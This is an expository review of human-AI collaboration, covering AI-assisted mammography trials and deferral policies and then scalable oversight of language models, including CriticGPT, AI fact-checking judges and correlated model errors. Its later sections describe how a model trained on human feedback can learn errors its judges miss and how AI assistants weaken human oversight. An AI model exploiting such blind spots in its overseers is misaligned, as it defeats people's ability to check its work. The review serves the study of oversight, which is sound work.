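The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings and had 29% more cancers detected, with almost the same number of false alarms. Gommers and colleagues report that the rate of interval cancers could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. The upper end is just inside the 20% margin the researchers had set for "not worse". Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts of these cancers. Fewer of them were invasive, large or of an aggressive type in the AI group, but the researchers offer those comparisons only as description.

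The rise in sensitivity may benefit patients less than it appears to. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Because the women were randomly assigned to two similar groups, most of the other 65 were probably cancers that would have surfaced later or never caused trouble. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding a dangerous cancer early is valuable, but treating a harmless one only hurts the patient, and two years of follow-up can't show which of these cancers were dangerous.

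A Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, helps explain why one reader was usually enough. The version of the AI that MASAI used had given a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers detected at screening, so a second radiologist in MASAI looked mainly at the small group of scans that contained most of the cancers. A weakness is that only 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, had scored 10, so more than half of them would have received a single reading.

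MASAI used the AI's risk score to decide which scans got a second reader, and to influence the first. Showing two radiologists the AI's advice on every scan would have saved no readings and given them far more advice to accept or reject. Hernström and colleagues call the score's intended effect a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to miss fewer cancers by expecting cancer in high-risk scans, and to raise fewer false alarms by not expecting it in low-risk ones. The trial introduced the score, the marks and the single readings together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

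The radiologists still rejected much of what the AI flagged. They were told to recall women whose scans fell in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these 655 women. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 who came back for tests. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. The radiologists did hold down the number of recalls, but whether they were right about those 400 women depends on how many turned out to have cancer.

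### Alerts after the reader has decided

Germany's PRAIM study kept two readers for every woman but changed when they saw the AI's assessment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 57% of the scans as normal. For the small number it rated highly suspicious, it displayed an alert only if a radiologist judged the scan clear. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

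This arrangement lets the radiologist judge each scan independently without making anyone read every scan twice. The alert appeared in only 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers. More than a third of those recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the study. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would have missed the 204 cancers without the alert, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

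The study's overall estimates are 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with no increase in the recall rate. These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustment because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some of them read the scans tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it, and the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4). Eisemann and colleagues tested their adjustment in several ways and it held up, but MASAI's random assignment provides stronger evidence. The PRAIM team also included staff of Vara, the company that makes the AI.

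Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. In the AI group, 1,905 women would have avoided a recall, but the 20 cancers found among them, about one for every 95 women, would have gone undetected. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 57% fewer readings. The calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so the true number among the "normal" scans is higher.

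In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, an AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. Mammography services have therefore done well with several arrangements in which the AI either directs the radiologists' attention or gives a separate opinion.

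### When to automate, assist or withhold

Deferral usually assumes that the expert works without seeing the AI's answer. A hospital could instead show the expert the answer, either on deferred cases only or on every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a way to compare these policies and tests it in an online fact-checking experiment.

At each level of AI confidence, researchers measure how often people are right after seeing the AI's prediction and compare that with how often the AI is right. This method doesn't require a theory of why people misuse advice. The example below has equal numbers of cases at three levels of confidence.

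| AI's confidence | AI alone | Person shown the prediction | Person without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| Medium | 85% | 82% | 73% |
| Low | 60% | 73% | 72% |

Showing people the AI's prediction on every case gives an average accuracy of 82.3%. Accuracy rises to 84.7% when the AI decides the high- and medium-confidence cases and a person decides the rest unaided. Showing the person the AI's predictions on those remaining cases raises it only to 85.0%. People reject some of the AI's correct predictions when it is confident, and its predictions help them little when it is unsure.

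The invented figures follow the pattern of the real result. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Automation and human judgment were both valuable, but once the confident cases were automated, the estimated gain from showing people the prediction was negligible. People gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The method also accurately predicted the performance of policies it had not been fitted to.

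The chest X-ray experiment led to a similar recommendation, though medicine is very different from fact-checking by online participants. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that each case should go to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist using AI, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected.

The two experiments give mixed evidence on whether to withhold uncertain predictions. The fact-checkers did slightly better with them, whereas the radiologists tended to become less accurate. The double counting that Amin and colleagues describe could explain why, but a hospital would have to test whether its own experts do better without these predictions.

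### Changing how experts see the advice

Many hospitals will keep an expert on every case for legal or ethical reasons. They can still change how and when the expert sees the AI's answer.

Having the expert answer first did not clearly improve accuracy in Everett and colleagues' trial, or stop the radiologists in Pesapane's study from abandoning correct answers. PRAIM's version adds less work than most because it alerts the radiologist only after a disagreement that matters. The median reading time was 99 seconds for scans the AI rated highly suspicious and 30 seconds for scans with no prediction, though suspicious scans would have taken longer anyway. The alerts can prevent a missed cancer but not a false alarm.

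Reflection prompts, or "cognitive forcing functions", make people stop and think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*, with about 200 online participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before seeing it, and others had to ask for it. People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these prompts than when they were just shown the AI's advice and explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

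Prompts that discourage people from following wrong AI advice don't address the opposite mistake, rejecting right advice. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians lost 17 correct answers by following wrong advice and 61 by rejecting right advice. A prompt that halved the first number would save eight or nine answers, but if it also made physicians reject right advice one-seventh more often, they would lose about as many.

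Displaying the AI's uncertainty helps only if it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Two systems might each be right 80% of the time, but one reports 80% confidence on every case, while the other reports 99% on half the cases and 61% on the rest. Both can be perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps an expert decide which answers to check. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* that thresholds be set before a trial begins, with a "gray zone" for uncertain cases. Using the AI's confidence to assign cases in this way reduces reliance on physicians' ability to interpret it, which has varied between studies.

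Berger and colleagues' tentative analysis suggests that feedback on outcomes may help experts learn when to believe the AI. There is another hint of this in MASAI, where the AI-supported group's lead in cancer detection was about 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have got used to the system and learned from the results of follow-up tests, though chance could also explain the change. A radiologist soon learns from these tests whether a woman she recalled has cancer, but she learns about a cancer she missed only months or years later, if at all. To provide that missing feedback, the hospital would have to trace interval cancers and show the old scans to the people who read them.

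A newer approach gives the expert the evidence that the AI's recommendation leaves out. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a text, such as a radiologist's report, alongside another system's recommendation. They rewarded the model for pointing out a finding only if that finding could improve the best possible decision beyond what the recommendation already allowed. For example, if a vision system had already taken an enlarged heart into account, the model would earn nothing for mentioning it.

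That could reduce double counting, since the expert sees mainly new information. Guo and colleagues report better human decisions in a controlled study, but the task was moderating online content. For the medical version, they interviewed one cardiologist and one internist. The method also needs many past cases with known outcomes, and it has to be repeated if an update changes what the AI's recommendation covers.

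### Working alone, with audits

Some medical AI already makes decisions without a physician. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist or be tested again in 12 months, without anyone having to interpret the images. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported that the software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

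This arrangement divides the work by the software's result. The specialist sees the patients the software flags and will soon discover its false alarms. The patients it wrongly clears go home, so nobody learns of those errors unless someone looks for them. An audit therefore has to include a random sample of cleared patients, whose photographs specialists grade without knowing the software's answer.

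The rarer the errors, the larger the sample has to be. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, the trial's figures imply that about one in 65 cleared patients has it. Checking 1,000 of them would turn up about 15 errors, enough to notice if the rate doubled. Mammography is much harder to audit. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans the AI had tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. The table shows what a random audit of such scans would be likely to find.

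| Scans audited | Missed cancers expected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 42% |
| 17,500 | 3 | 5% |
| 58,000 | 10 | under 0.01% |

A screening service that audited 5,000 scans and found no cancers would learn very little. It would need to audit about 58,000 to have a little over an 80% chance of noticing that the rate of missed cancers had doubled. Similarly, if physicians in Utah's pilot with Doctronic find no errors in the first 250 renewals they review, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

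An audit can find more errors by sampling some groups more heavily. For example, an AI might miss 17 cancers among 100,000 scans it tagged normal, with 12 of them in the 10,000 scans it came closest to flagging. A random sample of 5,000 would include about one cancer. Taking 4,000 from the borderline group and 1,000 from the rest would include about five. The auditors can then estimate the total by giving more weight to cancers found in the group they sampled less heavily. They would still know little about the other 90,000 scans, where the AI might be confidently making a mistake that nobody expected. Patients with implants, images from a new scanner and groups that were scarce in the training data also deserve extra checks.

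The auditors will miss cancers too, especially if they read thousands of healthy scans in a row. Mixing in scans from women known to have cancer would keep them alert and reveal how many they overlook. A service can also use cancer registries to match every cleared woman against later diagnoses, as the MASAI researchers did. This counts interval cancers without drawing a sample or depending on anyone's reading, but the service has to wait two years.

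An update may come sooner than that. In the Norwegian comparison, a newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A service that had audited the old version would have to check the new one too, starting with past scans whose outcomes it already knows.

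## Do experts helped by AI judge the output of AI systems better?

A screening service can eventually check its AI's decisions against a cancer registry. Developers of language models often have no such record for an open-ended answer or a new piece of code, so they ask people to judge it. They also use these judgments to train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

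A model can therefore learn to make errors that its judges miss. Suppose it writes two programs for the same task, one that works and one that looks more complete but has a hidden security flaw. If 30% of judges notice the flaw and the rest prefer the flawed program, training favours that program in 70% of comparisons. A better model may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are likely to be harder to see. People who miss such errors during training will probably also miss them when they check the finished model.

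Some researchers want to give the judges an AI assistant, an approach known as scalable or amplified oversight. It has the same difficulties as AI advice in medicine, with the added problem that the assistant may be closely related to the model it is checking.

### OpenAI's code critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. They asked the contractors to confirm that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

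Contractors then reviewed code either alone or with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT on its own caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. Contractors also compared reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews to a person's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made itself.

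CriticGPT also invented problems and complained about trivial ones. The table compares the reviews of code containing ChatGPT's own errors.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The team achieved augmentation but not synergy in finding serious problems, though it did better than CriticGPT when false alarms are also counted. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, so McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT more thorough by having it list more complaints, but it then raised more false alarms. At a similar rate of false alarms, the team was more thorough than CriticGPT at any setting they tried. Contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments and less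 often added their own, so they mainly filtered out its false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some critiques may have wrongly persuaded contractors to lower the rating. Still, the result suggests that a critic can help people find errors already in training data.

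The tests with known bugs could not include the most worrying kind of error, mistakes that the model tends to make and people tend to overlook, because people had written the inserted bugs and had already caught the natural ones. The programs were also short. Nobody trained a model on the assisted judgments to see whether it wrote better code, although that was the purpose of helping the judges.

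### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared an AI judge with online raters at fact-checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The judge searched the web and decided whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the judge's confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote of the raters, who were not trained fact-checkers, was right 80.6% of the time.

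Jain and colleagues then used a form of deferral, keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the raters' vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so the switch raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is synergy, though the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences, because they chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

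They also tried nine kinds of AI assistance for the raters. The table shows how three of the nine affected individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |
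| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without assistance |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when they were right and did the most harm when they were wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also led raters to over-rely on the AI. The only assistance that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy was search results and quotations, which left them to reach their own conclusion. Jain and colleagues also tried a "debate", in which raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. It caused no measurable over-reliance but didn't help either, perhaps because raters ignored so much text.

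When raters who saw the evidence voted on the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Practice may account for part of that gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of individual raters without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and raters who were shown everything, including the verdict and confidence, were less accurate than those with no assistance. Specialists might respond more like these practised raters than like the beginners, but the study didn't test any.

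### Fewer corrections of the AI's mistakes

Two follow-ups used harder tasks, and the gains mostly disappeared. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested raters and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions that included reading long documents and detecting deception. Giving people the questions on which the AI was unsure raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People gained mainly by accepting correct suggestions and did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong. Splitting questions into smaller ones helped with fact-finding and long documents but not with detecting deception, which matters a great deal for overseeing AI.

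*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human raters with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 3,957 tasks, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The majority answer of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. They erred on different tasks often enough that choosing the right answer whenever either gave it would have scored 78.0%.

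Showing raters three possible answers from Sonnet barely changed their overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the tasks Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Out of 1,000 tasks, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong, and raters would get about 127 of those right without seeing its answers but only about 71 after seeing them.

In a second arrangement, Google's Gemini split each task into parts and answered most of them itself. Raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the tasks that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy alone would therefore mislead a developer who can already use Gemini as a judge, because people are most useful to that developer on the tasks that Gemini gets wrong.

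Raters also judged the safety of detailed, unsafe plans less accurately with assistance. Their accuracy was 89.7% without it, 81.2% with Sonnet's and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so assistance may not have caused all of the difference. They also tested many rules for choosing between the raters' answer and the AI's. On average, even the best rule for each combination of raters and AI did slightly worse than using the better of the two alone.

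### When the assistant has the same blind spots

An assistant can't point out an error it doesn't recognise. A reviewer might then look less closely at the faulty passage, much as experienced radiologists missed more of the cancers that an AI had left unmarked. The assistant is more likely to miss an error if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in that study started from the same partly trained model.

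Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that are each right on 900 of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, a chance agreement of 82%. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. They then share 55 errors instead of 10. A developer who used the second model to check the first would find that it also got 55 of the first model's 100 errors wrong. (Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different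 wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gives to every option.)

They applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Choosing an assistant from another company may therefore protect a developer less against shared mistakes as models improve.

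Similarity also affected how models graded each other. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine AI judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy.

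The evidence is correlational and comes from old models answering multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish how often a current critic and a current programming model overlook the same bug. Shi and colleagues' newer results suggest that people are still more independent judges of a model's output than another model is. The error correlation was 0.41 between a model and people working without assistance, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. But when people had assistance, their errors became more like the model's.

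### Expert judgment of AI research

AI companies increasingly use models to do AI research, so experts also have to judge whether the results are sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could fail even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Research on making AI systems behave as people intend includes questions with no clear test of success, and the AI and its human reviewers could miss the same systematic error. The researchers would then wrongly believe a new system was safe.

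In the first careful tests of open-ended AI research, the experts easily saw that the work was poor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, but they dropped promising ideas after weak experiments. One tried a few methods that failed and concluded that no method of that kind would work.

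The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of review, but it listed fundamental flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its more lenient opinion too much weight.

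This suggests that an AI reviewer could help an expert by listing possible flaws, leaving the expert to decide which ones ruin the paper. Kirgis and colleagues did not test that arrangement. Because both papers were poor, the researchers also can't tell whether the agents' reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

The experts had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers. They also knew the subject unusually well after months of work on it. Ordinary expert review is less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

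AI does better when a benchmark can score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, had AI systems develop training methods to reduce ten faults in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the best automated ones, and starting the AI from their ideas didn't improve its results.

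The comparison gave the AI an advantage, because the researchers had only one attempt at producing a method and the paper compared their work with the best automated methods. Those methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark held back from development, so they probably did not just exploit quirks of the original tests. But the study compared how well people and AI invent methods, not how well they judge them. It covers faults that benchmarks already measure, where developers depend least on expert judgment.

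### When there is more code than people can review

Software companies already face a shortage of expert judgment. Developers normally submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as its developers wrote more code with AI. After the company introduced a productivity mandate, AI-written pull requests were about 56% larger than others. Even after adjusting for size, human reviewers left about 9% more comments on them, and they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

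The company accepted AI-written requests as often as others, but this is weak evidence that the code was equally good, because reviewers may have become more lenient and, late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some requests automatically. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, which is more reassuring. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so this measure can also miss errors that reviewers overlook.

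Using AI to review code doesn't seem to remove the difficulty of reviewing large amounts of it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, nearly all of whom had some experience of AI review, and found no support for the idea that it does. The survey can't establish cause, since developers with too much to review may be the ones who turn to AI. One developer interviewed for the study sometimes used an AI comment only to find the relevant line of code, then examined the line and reached their own conclusion. This resembles the evidence-only assistance that worked best in the DeepMind study, but it saves less time than accepting the AI's verdict.
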